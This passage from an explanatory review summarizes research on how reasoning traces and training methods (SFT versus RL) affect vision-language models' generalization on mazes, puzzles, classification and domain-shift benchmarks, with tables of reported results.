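A larger map is not always a harder one, because the player may start next to the treasure. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between start and goal:

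d = max(|row of start − row of goal|, |column of start − column of goal|)

In training, d was never more than 5. It averages only 4.5 on 10×10 maps with random positions, so many of these maps are like a small training map surrounded by empty space and extra holes. A separate test used only larger maps with d of at least 6.

### Larger maps and distant goals

| Input | Trace | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, random positions | Larger maps, distant goals |
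|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Image | Description | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Grid | None | 82% | 38% | 1% |
| Grid | Grid + description | 91% | 59% | 41% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Description | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates + description | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | A* search | 98% | 89% | 74% |

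With image input, reasoning raised accuracy only on map sizes seen in training. The 2-point differences on larger maps are small enough to be due to chance. Relative robustness on maps with random positions fell from 42% to 36% with reasoning. When the goal was distant, the model failed almost completely with or without a reasoning trace.

Even when given coordinates as text, the model reached only 7% of distant goals without a trace and 9% with a description. Accuracy rose to 75% when the trace listed the coordinates after every move, and to 83% when it also described each move.

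Scores on larger maps can be misleading, which is why the test with distant goals matters. A model that received its maps as written descriptions and reasoned in descriptions scored 58% on larger maps with random positions, well above most other formats, but 2% on distant goals.

Neuhaus and colleagues also separated distance from map size by placing every training map at a random position inside a 10×10 map, so that all maps had the same size and only the distance to the goal was new. Distant goals were still hard. Accuracy on them was 1% or less for every kind of input, both without a trace and with description traces. It reached 36% with coordinate traces, 55% with coordinates and descriptions, and 62% with A* traces.

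The image models did poorly in this experiment even at distances they had trained on. Without a reasoning trace, accuracy fell from 70% at a distance of 2 to 3% at a distance of 5. Some of their weakness on larger maps may therefore be a general difficulty with longer routes and smaller cells that existed before the shift.

Models that solve mazes by generating a video also seem to do worse on long paths than on large maps. The model in *Thinking in Frames* (2026) did well on larger grids, but its accuracy fell to between 36% and 42% when the path was longer than any in training. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with fine-tuning on small mazes improving its video model's performance on larger and more intricate ones in all five types of maze tested.

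### Why it helps to write down the position

A list of moves does not show where the player is. Before choosing the next move, a model that writes only moves has to add up all the earlier ones:

position after k moves = start + move₁ + move₂ + … + moveₖ

This sum gets longer as the route does. A model trained on short routes may never have learned to compute it for a route of 12 moves. If the trace states the position each time, the model only has to make one small update:

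new position = last written position + latest move

The update is the same on the first move as on the twentieth, and on a 4×4 map as on a 10×10 one, so a long route becomes a series of familiar steps.

Description traces lack this advantage. A sentence such as "the goal is up and right, so go up" gives the goal's direction from the player but not the player's position, which the model still has to work out from the earlier moves.

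Each update also has to be very reliable. If every step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model completes a 4-step route 92% of the time and a 14-step route 75% of the time. With a 90% chance per step, those rates fall to 66% and 23%. A compact format may make updates more reliable. To update a grid, the model has to copy up to 100 symbols and move one to the right place, while with coordinates it only has to copy a short list and change one number. This could explain why coordinate traces did so much better than grid traces, though Neuhaus and colleagues did not test this.

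Notation made a surprisingly large difference. In the experiment with 10×10 maps, the researchers also tried spreadsheet labels, such as b3 instead of (2,1). This change raised accuracy on distant goals from 36% to 54% for coordinate traces, but lowered it from 55% to 34% for traces with coordinates and descriptions. Small differences between formats are therefore not strong evidence that one is better. The gap between traces with and without positions is much larger and appears in both notations.

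### Does this work with images?

Every fine-tuned model that did well on distant goals received the map as text. Neuhaus and colleagues tested image input without a trace and with description traces, but not with coordinate traces, so their results do not show whether a model given an image could reach distant goals by writing down positions. Reading the map from an image would add a source of error, because the model would first have to find the player, the goal and every hole.

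The nearest evidence suggests that this is difficult. Li and colleagues, whose results Neuhaus and colleagues list, trained Anole-7B, which can produce both text and images, on FrozenLake pictures. On familiar sizes, the model scored 64% with traces that included coordinates and the map's layout, compared with 78% for direct answers. Scores were higher with the trace on 3×3 maps (94% against 83%) but much lower on 6×6 maps (39% against 75%). This would be expected if the model misread more positions as maps grew, although the different model and traces could also explain the contrast with Neuhaus and colleagues.

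A model can also track the map in visual form. LatentUM, built on a 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model and trained on 18,000 FrozenLake examples, generates a move and then visual tokens that represent the new map. In tests by Neuhaus and colleagues, it solved 99% of maps of familiar sizes, 27% of larger ones and 4% of those with distant goals. Tracking the state after every move is therefore not enough if the representation does not generalize to larger maps.

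Another visual method, Mirage, generates an internal picture of the path before it answers. Neuhaus and colleagues retrained it with the pictures shuffled, so that each maze came with the wrong path. On mazes of familiar sizes, this version was 77% accurate, compared with 76% for the version trained on the correct pictures. The model had apparently learned to solve these mazes without using the picture. Neither version reached more than 3% of distant goals.

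*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) found a similar loss with written traces on image input. It trained two models on 47,800 mazes from 3×5 to 5×5 and tested them on 6×6 mazes. Success fell from 52.6% to 5.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 70.0% to 8.0% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Even on the hardest familiar mazes, the models had scored 33.0% and 46.5%, respectively. When Gemma 3 also generated visual sketches during its reasoning, it solved 10.0% of the larger mazes, or four more out of 200. The experiment did not include a version trained to answer directly, so it cannot show whether the traces helped or harmed performance.

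### Models that turn the picture into text

Much stronger models can solve larger mazes from pictures, and they seem to do it by first writing the maze out as text. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 maze images. The main set has 100 mazes of up to 13×13 cells, and the other ten are 20×20. A model must say whether a path exists and, if so, give a shortest one. (BFS in the title stands for breadth-first search, which explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on.)

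Both GPT models solved far more mazes with reasoning than without it. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the 100 main mazes with reasoning turned off, 92 with low effort and 96 with medium effort. GPT-5.4 solved 12, 85 and 91 at the same settings. But more reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 31 with low effort and 29 with medium effort.

Rodríguez Salgado argues that the models convert the image into a text grid and then list possible paths step by step, rather than tracing the path visually. The evidence is clearest for the Claude models, whose output shows the grid and the search. On an 8×8 maze, for example, two of them wrote out an incorrect 10×10 grid, which made their search for a path useless.

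To check whether reading the picture was the main problem, Rodríguez Salgado gave two models the correct grid as text. With low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 then solved 90 mazes instead of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 instead of 2. In the two-factor illustration, this raises the chance of reading the maze correctly to nearly 1. Accuracy rose sharply because the inference was already good.

Instructions did not easily change the method. When a prompt told the models to trace the path by eye without writing a grid, Sonnet 4.6 wrote one anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the ordinary one.

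GPT-5.5 solved only four of the ten 20×20 mazes. Three of those had no path, so it found a correct path in only one of the seven mazes that had one. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to the length of the search. This explanation fits two of the failures, in which the model reached the limit of 8,192 output tokens, but not all of them. In three others, the model gave a path of the right length that did not match the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest paths for each maze, so some of these answers may have been correct if the maze had more than 50.

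MazeBench tests difficulty more than distribution shift, since developers may have trained the models on many mazes. It does suggest that reasoning could work on pictures of larger mazes if the model first transcribes the maze accurately, then uses the same kind of written tracking that succeeded in FrozenLake.

### Maps that require detours

A model that succeeds on larger maps with distant goals has not necessarily learned to solve mazes in general. In both the training set and the map-size tests, about 90% of the maps have a shortest solution that uses only one or two directions, such as up and right. Only 11 of the 1,000 training maps require all four.

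Neuhaus and colleagues therefore built extra test maps where even the simplest shortest path needs three or four directions, or makes many turns. Accuracy collapsed:

| Test maps | Trace | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, random positions | Larger maps, distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three directions | Coordinates + description | 61% | 22% | 15% |
| Three directions | A* search | 88% | 48% | 35% |
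| Four directions | Coordinates + description | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Four directions | A* search | 52% | 17% | 4% |
| Five turns | Coordinates + description | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Five turns | A* search | 46% | 11% | 13% |

The model that had reached 83% of distant goals failed on most 4×4 maps that required moving in all four directions, so map size and distance are not the only things that make a maze hard for it. These winding maps also have more holes and longer paths than the standard ones, so the number of directions may not be the only cause of the failures.

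The way the program wrote the descriptions probably contributed. At each step, it named the directions that led towards the goal and checked them for holes. If they were blocked, it turned another way, always following the known solution, but it never explained why one detour would work and another would lead to a dead end. A model could learn from these descriptions to head for the goal and step around a hole, which is enough for most of the training maps.

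A* traces did better because they include the search itself, returning to another cell on the list when a promising one leads to a dead end. A* solves every map that has a solution, so the collapse on four-direction maps shows that even this model had not fully learned the algorithm it was writing out.

Showing several routes through the same map also helped. Neuhaus and colleagues gave the model up to five solutions for each of the 1,000 maps, including routes up to four steps longer than the shortest. With coordinates and descriptions, accuracy on maps of familiar sizes rose from 61% to 81% with three directions and from 14% to 45% with four. Adding only the other shortest routes did not help on these maps (58% and 13%), so the longer routes seem to be the useful ones. The extra solutions also added training steps, but longer training on the original examples had changed little.

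Further training reversed most of the collapse. After the researchers continued training the A* model on 1,000 four-direction maps, its accuracy on new ones rose from 52% to 96% at familiar sizes and from 17% to 55% on larger maps. It also improved on maps with many turns, although the researchers had not selected the training maps for their turns. On larger maps with five turns, accuracy rose from 11% to 52%. Training on only ten extra maps brought no consistent benefit, so the model could learn to handle detours but needed many examples of them.

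### What fine-tuning did to newer models

Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the experiment with three small models from the newer Qwen3.5 family, again with maps written as coordinates. The table shows the models' accuracy on larger maps with distant goals.

| Training | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15% | 78% | 26% |
| Coordinate traces | 50% | 61% | 90% |
| Coordinates + description | 66% | 50% | 87% |
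| The same, with up to three solutions per map | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| A* search | 75% | 83% | 88% |

Learning to imitate coordinate traces made the 2-billion-parameter model less accurate. Without them, it already solved 98% of maps of familiar sizes and 78% of those with distant goals. Fine-tuning on coordinate traces lowered these scores to 95% and 61%, and adding descriptions lowered the score on distant goals further, to 50%. In the experiment where all maps were 10×10, coordinate traces lowered accuracy on distant goals from 64% to 26%, while A* traces raised it to 76%.

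The model probably already had a method that worked on longer routes, and fine-tuning replaced it with one learned only on short routes. On winding maps, too, the original 2-billion-parameter model did much better than the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Without extra training, it solved 77% of four-direction maps of familiar sizes and 42% of larger ones. Its earlier training may have included similar puzzles.

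Larger models did not consistently do better. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model did far worse than the 2-billion-parameter one, but its score depended on how the researchers read its answers. Across all the map-size and distance tests, it scored 3% if they took its first boxed answer and 29% if they took its last. After fine-tuning on coordinate traces, scores rose with model size, from 50% to 61% to 90%. With traces that combined coordinates and descriptions, the 2-billion-parameter model scored lowest of the three. The largest model improved with every kind of trace, while the middle one improved on its original score only with A* traces or several solutions per map.

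### Short traces and long ones

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about written reasoning. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mazes, but gave it pictures. Their mazes have walls between cells instead of holes. They compared four kinds of trace:

- Language traces describe the route in words, using compass directions.
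- Grounding traces give the pixel coordinates of each step, and include wrong turns and corrections.
- Visual traces also draw the attempted path on the image, which the model then sees.
- The shortest grounded traces contain only the path, as a list of cells.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,000 examples of each kind and then used RL with another 20,000 mazes. After RL, all four versions reached 100% on the training sizes, from 4×4 to 6×6. Reaching 100% took about half as many RL steps with visual traces as with language traces. The version with the shortest traces learned even faster.

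Training on the shortest traces also gave the best results on larger mazes. Du and colleagues tested models on 7×7 mazes after training on 4×4 to 6×6, and again after training on 6×6 only. In a third, harder experiment, they fine-tuned on 4×4 to 6×6, used RL on 7×7 to 9×9, and tested on 10×10. They published the results as training curves, without final scores for each size. In the last two experiments, they compared the shortest traces only with visual ones, and the visual version was also worse on the training mazes. Some of the lead on larger mazes may therefore come from better learning overall rather than greater robustness.

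All these tests also use mazes only one size larger than the training mazes, and Du and colleagues did not report results for distant goals separately. Such tests can miss a severe weakness. In FrozenLake, the image model without a trace scored 52% on 6×6 maps and 51% on 7×7 maps with random positions, but only 2% on 7×7 maps with distant goals.

Still, the two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. The shortest trace in Du and colleagues' mazes is just the answer, so by the usual definition the model that produces it answers directly. But that answer is a list of cells, which gives the position after every move and so contains most of what made the coordinate traces useful. The direct answers in FrozenLake list only the moves. For the small map above, a list of moves would be "left, up, up, right", while a list of cells would be "(2,1), (2,0), (1,0), (0,0),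 (0,1)".

The long traces also differ in more than length. A program generated the FrozenLake traces, which followed a correct route or a correct search. In Du and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the long traces. It had the solution but had to write as if it were discovering it, with mistakes along the way. The extra text may have taught the model bad habits as well as useful ones. RL could also have reduced the need for detailed traces, because it rewarded any valid path the model found.

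Within FrozenLake, length had no clear relation to accuracy. These are the average lengths of correct responses on larger maps with distant goals:

| Input | Trace | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | None | 21 | 7% |
| Coordinates | Description | 154 | 9% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates | 474 | 75% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates + description | 646 | 83% |
| Grid | Grid + description | 1,459 | 41% |
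| Coordinates | A* search | 2,196 | 74% |
| Table | Table + description | 3,904 | 25% |

The best trace on this test was about a sixth as long as the worst combined trace. A trace must be long enough to record what the next step depends on, which on these maps is mainly the player's position. Redrawing the whole map takes many more tokens and gives the model more chances to make copying errors. On winding maps, the next step also depends on which routes have already failed, so the longer A* traces are worth using.

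Token counts in MazeBench fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 at low effort used about 1,100 tokens per solved maze, while Claude Opus 4.7 used about 13,200. These figures include tokens spent on failed attempts, which makes weak models look worse. When Rodríguez Salgado replaced the picture with the correct text grid, Opus 4.7 needed only about 2,300 tokens per solved maze. In many of its long traces, it had been searching a maze that it had misread.

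## Training models to reason and what transfers

In the maze experiments, Neuhaus and colleagues varied the traces but always trained with SFT. Studies of other tasks often compare a model trained with SFT to one trained with RL, and treat the RL model as the one that learned to reason. This can confuse the effect of the training algorithm with the effect of the reasoning trace. Either algorithm can train a model to answer directly or to write a trace first, so isolating the trace's effect requires keeping the algorithm the same.

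### Changed rules and new surroundings

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known comparison of the two algorithms. The researchers first used SFT to teach the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model to follow the answer format. They then trained the resulting model further with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

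In one of their tasks, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. To test the model on a changed rule, the researchers made them count as 11, 12 and 13. To test a visual change, they kept the rule but trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones.

In the other task, the model navigates using street photographs and written instructions. It trains with compass directions such as "north", and the changed rule requires relative ones such as "left". For the visual change, the researchers trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 new routes in nine cities around the world.

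| Out-of-distribution test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, changed rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, changed rule (single steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The percentages for new cities correspond to 3 of the 18 routes at baseline, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. SFT's drop is therefore only one route, but RL's gain of 11 is large even for such a small test.

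Chu and colleagues published the in-distribution results as training curves, without final scores. On card images, SFT did worse than RL even in-distribution. They tried many learning rates, but no SFT run exceeded about 30%. Some of SFT's weakness on the shifted cards may come from failing to learn the game. In a text-only version of the navigation task, SFT lowered single-step accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. The changes were smaller in a text-only version of the card game, where SFT lowered accuracy under the changed rule from 11.5% to 3.4% and RL raised it to 15.0%.

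These results provide little evidence about whether a model should reason, because every version in the experiments by Chu and colleagues writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Both methods train the model to fill in the same intermediate fields. For cards, it lists the cards and their numbers and then writes the formula. For navigation, it describes what it sees and picks out the current instruction before choosing an action.

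The two methods differ in more than the algorithm. During RL, a program checked each card formula and let the model try again, up to five times, while SFT used single correct answers. The test also allowed repeated attempts, which suited the RL model. In the text-only card game, RL raised accuracy on the changed rule by only 0.5 points with one round of checking, but by 6.0 points with ten. Practice at revising is not the whole explanation, because SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback still transferred poorly. RL also penalised the model for misreading the cards, which may be why it improved card recognition while SFT made it worse.

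The example prompt for the changed card rule also contains a leftover instruction that face cards count as 10. If the real prompts did too, some models may have failed by following it.

### Reinforcement learning without a trace

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models with the same algorithm, GRPO, with and without a reasoning trace. In the thinking version, they prompted the model to reason before answering and gave it one reward for the right format and another for a correct answer. In the direct version, they prompted the model for only the answer and rewarded it only if its whole output exactly matched the correct answer, so any output that included reasoning earned no reward.

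Their clearest test of transfer uses 11 image classification datasets, covering subjects such as pets, textures and aircraft. They divided the classes in each dataset into two groups and trained the 2-billion-parameter model on four images of each class in one group. The model then classified images from both groups by choosing from a list of names.

| Training | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
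| None | 62.1% | 66.3% |
| SFT on labels | 67.4% | 70.7% |
| RL with a trace | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| RL without a trace | 83.4% | 81.9% |

Replacing SFT with RL raised accuracy on new classes by 11.2 points when the model still answered directly. Adding a reasoning trace then lowered it by 2.7 points.

Two datasets with very long lists of names, ImageNet and SUN397, raise RL's average lead over SFT on new classes, because SFT left the model less accurate on them than before training. Without those two, the lead is only 3.7 points. On flowers, SFT did better, scoring 95.0% against 76.7% for the better RL version. The harm from the reasoning trace is smaller but more consistent, since the direct version scored higher on new classes in all 11 datasets. The largest gap was on car models, at 87.0% to 75.7%. But reasoning lowered accuracy almost as much on the training classes (2.3 points) as on the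 new ones, so it mostly made the model a worse classifier rather than a less robust one.

Tests on entirely new datasets gave a similar result. Li, Zhong and colleagues trained models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Models trained to answer directly usually transferred better than those trained with reasoning traces, except to pets and aircraft. When the models trained with traces were told to answer without reasoning first, their accuracy always fell on the training dataset but often rose on the others. The weights were the same with and without the trace, so the trace itself seems to help on familiar data and harm on unfamiliar data. However, the models had also practised the reasoning prompt on the familiar data, which may explain some of the benefit there.

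The results for other tasks depend on the size of the model and the kind of problem:

| Test | 2B with trace | 2B without | 7B with trace | 7B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench (spatial questions) | 70.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA (similar to training puzzles) | 52.5% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA (a different kind of puzzle) | 27.7% | 29.2% | 24.8% | 29.4% |
| MathVista (mixed mathematics) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
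| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 16.5% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

(Another table in the paper gives 24.8% instead of 27.7% for the small model on AlgoPuzzleVQA.)

Reasoning traces helped the larger model on both mathematics tests. The small model gained only on MathVision and on the word problems in MathVista, which are hard to answer without calculating. Direct answering did much better on the familiar puzzles at both sizes, but it lost most of that lead on the different kind of puzzle. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the direct version led by 9.4 points on familiar puzzles and trailed by 1.6 points on the others. Learning to answer directly may therefore have made the models better at one family of puzzles without helping them much elsewhere.

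Reasoning also transferred better in a test of finding objects from a description. The models were trained on RefCOCO, where the descriptions are fairly plain, and then tested on LISA, where they often require some inference. After 600 training steps, thinking and direct answering were nearly equal on RefCOCO (90.6% and 90.8%). On LISA, thinking scored 63.1%, direct answering 61.8%, and SFT 54.8%. Thinking had led direct answering by 3.9 points after 100 steps, so its lead might have shrunk further with more training.

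### Why the trace gets in the way

Li, Zhong and colleagues think reasoning traces cause problems both during training and when the model answers. To separate the two, they gave models trained with traces an empty trace at test time. On familiar puzzles, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 66.6% to 76.9%, closing almost three-quarters of the gap with the version trained without traces. On spatial questions, it closed only about a fifth of the gap for the 2-billion-parameter model, so the main problem there seems to be what the model learned in training.

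They attribute the training problem to the long text that comes before the rewarded answer, which they say makes it harder for the model to learn which answers are right. To test this, they had the model answer first and explain afterwards. On the puzzles and the spatial questions, this version learned faster and scored higher than the one that reasoned first. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 64.7% on familiar puzzles when it answered first, 52.5% when it reasoned first, and 70.9% when it didn't reason.

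The traces were also often poor. The small model tended to write empty remarks, such as "this is a photo of" followed by the class name. The larger model wrote more useful reasoning but sometimes gave an answer that contradicted it, like the RL-trained models in Zhao and colleagues' study. The accuracy reward checks only the final answer, which was right far more often than the trace's conclusion when the two disagreed.

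All these models have at most 7 billion parameters and had no SFT on good traces before RL. A model that already reasons well could benefit more. The paper on Med-R1, a VLM for medical scans covered in the next section, also compares RL with and without traces.

### Answers or traces in supervised training

The effect of traces looks different under SFT, where the model can imitate good reasoning instead of having to invent it. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-RFT*, trained Qwen2-VL models on three tasks and tested each on a shifted version:

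- Counting: arithmetic questions about simple 3D blocks, then about more varied objects in the Super-CLEVR dataset.
- Structure: geometry problems from one collection, then from another called Geometry3K.
- Spatial transformation: working out which actions changed one 3D scene into another, first from a central view and then from the left and right.

They compared SFT on answers, SFT on traces, RL with traces, and SFT on some traces followed by RL. In the table, the first number in each cell is in-distribution accuracy and the second is accuracy under shift, averaged over the left and right views for the spatial task.

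| Model and training | Counting | Structure | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, none | 82.4% → 32.0% | 25.9% → 20.6% | 3.8% → 4.6% |
| 2B, SFT on answers | 96.2% → 39.2% | 51.3% → 22.5% | 77.4% → 49.8% |
| 2B, SFT on traces | 85.5% → 46.5% | 43.1% → 25.3% | 64.4% → 43.0% |
| 2B, RL | 98.4% → 44.8% | 47.7% → 32.5% | 42.1% → 33.7% |
| 2B, SFT on traces, then RL | 96.8% → 51.2% | 49.0% → 33.1% | 74.6% → 64.1% |
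| 7B, none | 98.6% → 42.1% | 43.3% → 43.9% | 13.5% → 12.8% |
| 7B, SFT on answers | 95.0% → 33.9% | 51.3% → 25.4% | 82.2% → 54.6% |
| 7B, SFT on traces | 87.3% → 42.4% | 50.5% → 33.0% | 81.3% → 47.9% |
| 7B, RL | 99.4% → 53.0% | 55.0% → 54.8% | 67.7% → 56.7% |
| 7B, SFT on traces, then RL | 95.6% → 51.0% | 59.3% → 49.3% | 80.0% → 59.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave lower in-distribution accuracy than fine-tuning on answers in all six comparisons, but it did better under distribution shift on counting and structure at both model sizes. Relative robustness on counting rose from 41% to 54% for the small model and from 36% to 49% for the large one. Training on traces therefore made these models more robust, except on the spatial task, where it lowered accuracy on both familiar and new views.

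In counting, SFT on traces helped the models with new combinations of steps, but hardly at all with new-looking objects. Some Super-CLEVR questions mix addition and subtraction in a way that the training questions never did. On these, SFT on traces scored 36.8% at 2 billion parameters and 33.6% at 7 billion, compared with 5.2% and 8.0% for SFT on answers. On question types the models had seen in training, the two kinds of SFT were close (49.7% and 51.1% for the small model, 45.3% and 42.5% for the large one).

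RL alone didn't give the small model this ability. The model scored 5.2% on the mixed questions, the same as with SFT on answers, probably because a model that almost never solves a type of problem rarely gets a reward for it. The large model reached 21.2% with RL alone and 35.6% with SFT on traces followed by RL.

SFT could also damage a skill the model already had. Without extra training, the large model scored 43.9% on Geometry3K. SFT on answers lowered this to 25.4% and SFT on traces to 33.0%, while RL raised it to 54.8%. One of the newer models in the maze experiments also lost accuracy from imitating traces. But Tan, Ji and colleagues did not train a version with RL and no trace, so the advantage of RL in their results could come from the algorithm alone.

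### Combining skills learned separately

The mixed counting questions combine operations that the models had practised separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this kind of shift in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*. They used pictures of coloured shapes to train Qwen2.5-VL models on two skills, calculating the total area of the shapes and finding the position of the shape closest to a given target. They then tested the models on finding the combined area of the target and its closest neighbour, a question that never appeared in training.

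After RL, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 17.4% of these questions correctly and the 7-billion-parameter model 31.2%. After SFT on traces, they scored 2.2% and 7.2%, below their 5.8% and 13.0% before training. The larger RL model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If it could combine the two skills freely and its errors were independent, it would score about 62% on these questions, roughly twice its actual score.

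The researchers then changed the goals as well. The model had to find the farthest shape instead of the closest, compare it with the target and give the area of the larger one. On this test, the RL-trained model scored 6.6% at 3 billion parameters and 40.4% at 7 billion. Even when finding the farthest shape was the whole task, the small model succeeded in only 44.0% of pictures, compared with 83.8% for the large model. The large model did better on this test than on the original combination, perhaps because it had to report one area instead of adding two.

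Reading the image seems to be the main obstacle. When Li, Zhang and colleagues described the shapes in text instead, in both training and testing, models trained with RL scored 93.0% and 81.2% on the original combination. This means the models could combine the skills, but not reliably from an image. Reasoning learned from text also transferred badly to images. After SFT on text alone, both models found the closest shape almost every time from a written description, but less than 5% of the time from an image.

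An obvious remedy is to have the model describe the image before it reasons. By itself, this did not help with combined questions:

| RL training, 7B | Areas | Positions | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 83.2% | 31.2% |
| With a description first | 87.4% | 84.6% | 28.0% |
| With rewards for intermediate results | 76.0% | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| With both | 73.8% | 88.4% | 52.8% |

The model earns intermediate rewards for correct steps, such as finding the right area for one shape or the right distance between two. A description is probably more useful when training also rewards accurate details. The full method also raised the small model's score on the combination with changed goals from 6.6% to 38.0%. The method requires a program with access to every shape's size and position, which is easy to arrange for generated pictures but much harder for photographs.

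Starting with SFT hurt performance here, although it often helped in *Reason-RFT*. Models trained with SFT for half of the steps and RL for the rest scored 2.6% and 1.0% on the original combination. The SFT examples showed how to solve each problem separately, and the models may have learned those two solutions too rigidly to combine them. Every version in this study wrote a reasoning trace, so there are no direct-answer scores for comparison.

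### Reasoning about unseen visual domains

The strongest positive result for reasoning traces under a visual shift comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*. They studied domain generalization, in which a model trains on several visual domains and is tested on one it has never seen. In the OfficeHome dataset, for example, a model may learn to recognise 65 kinds of household object from clip art, product pictures and photographs, and then be tested on paintings. In TerraIncognita, it learns to recognise animals in images from cameras in three places and is tested on images from a camera in a fourth.

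A printer looks different in a painting than in a photograph, but a description of its paper tray and buttons may be much the same for both. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a reasoning trace for every training image, without telling it the correct class. Each trace contains a description of the image, reasoning about the features that suggest a class, a check of that reasoning and a conclusion.

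They also tried to show that such traces vary less between domains than images do. They turned both into vectors with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that the distance between domains was 59% smaller for the traces. This is weak evidence, because distances from an image encoder and a text encoder are not directly comparable, and traces that name the same animal will have similar vectors whatever the picture looks like.

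One obstacle to training on the traces alone is that a trace is harder to learn than a label. After training on labels, InternVL3-8B gave 92.2% of the correct class words in the training data a probability above 75%. After training on traces, the share was 86.3%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning weights every word equally, so a one-word label in a 200-word trace makes up only 0.5% of what the model is trained to predict.

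The second obstacle is a mismatch in style. GPT-4o's reasoning traces described backgrounds, viewpoints and other details that InternVL3 would not normally mention. InternVL3 learned its own traces much more easily, but these were shorter and did little more than indicate the class.

The remedy, called RD-MLDG, has a part for each obstacle. First, the model trains on every image twice, once with a request for only the label and once with a request for the trace. For an image x with label y and a trace r of T tokens, the loss to minimise is

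L = −log P(y | x, label prompt) − (1/T) Σₜ log P(rₜ | x, reasoning prompt, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Dividing by T stops a long trace from outweighing the label. Next, the model writes its own traces for the training images, and the researchers keep only those that end with the correct class. These replace GPT-4o's traces in another round of training with the same loss. The researchers repeat this three times, and the share of traces they reject falls from 40% to 15%.

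These are the average accuracies on the unseen domains:

| Training | OfficeHome, 2B | OfficeHome, 8B | TerraIncognita, 2B | TerraIncognita, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.2% | 89.4% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o's traces only | 88.6% | 88.8% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| Labels and GPT-4o's traces | 90.4% | 90.6% | 68.7% | 67.2% |
| Full method | 91.1% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 70.7% |

Training on traces alone did slightly worse than training on labels alone in every column. The full method beat labels alone by about 2 points on OfficeHome and 4 to 4.5 points on TerraIncognita. The 6.1-point gain the paper reports for the 8-billion-parameter model on TerraIncognita is over training on traces alone. Model size made almost no difference.

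Some of the gain may have other causes. The full method trains in four stages, each with three passes through the data. If the label-only version had just one stage, it trained for much less time. GPT-4o's traces may also have been poor training data for the version trained only on them. GPT-4o identifies just 60.5% of the TerraIncognita animals correctly, and the filter the researchers describe, which selects complete and coherent traces, might have kept some that named the wrong animal. The scores also do not separate the effect of writing a trace at test time from that of training on traces. Training on traces could teach a model to notice useful features even when it answers directly.

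New classes were harder than new domains. In aircraft classification, training only on traces raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on training classes from 20.4% to 39.2%, but lowered it on new classes from 17.8% to 15.4%. The full method raised accuracy to 60.1% on training classes and 24.3% on new classes, gains of 39.7 and 6.5 percentage points.

### Difficult examples and the advantage of RL

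If RL transfers better even without a reasoning trace, something other than the trace must help. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that RL transfers better because of which examples the model learns from. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from questions it gets right every time or wrong every time, so RL in effect uses only questions of medium difficulty. With SFT, the model learns from every example, including those far beyond its ability.

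To test this, they had Qwen2.5-VL models answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then used SFT to train separate models on easy, medium and hard examples, with the same number of examples at each level. One of the tasks was to name objects in photographs from ImageNet. The shifted tests were ImageNet-R, which has drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which has natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

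| SFT data, 7B | ImageNet (familiar) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
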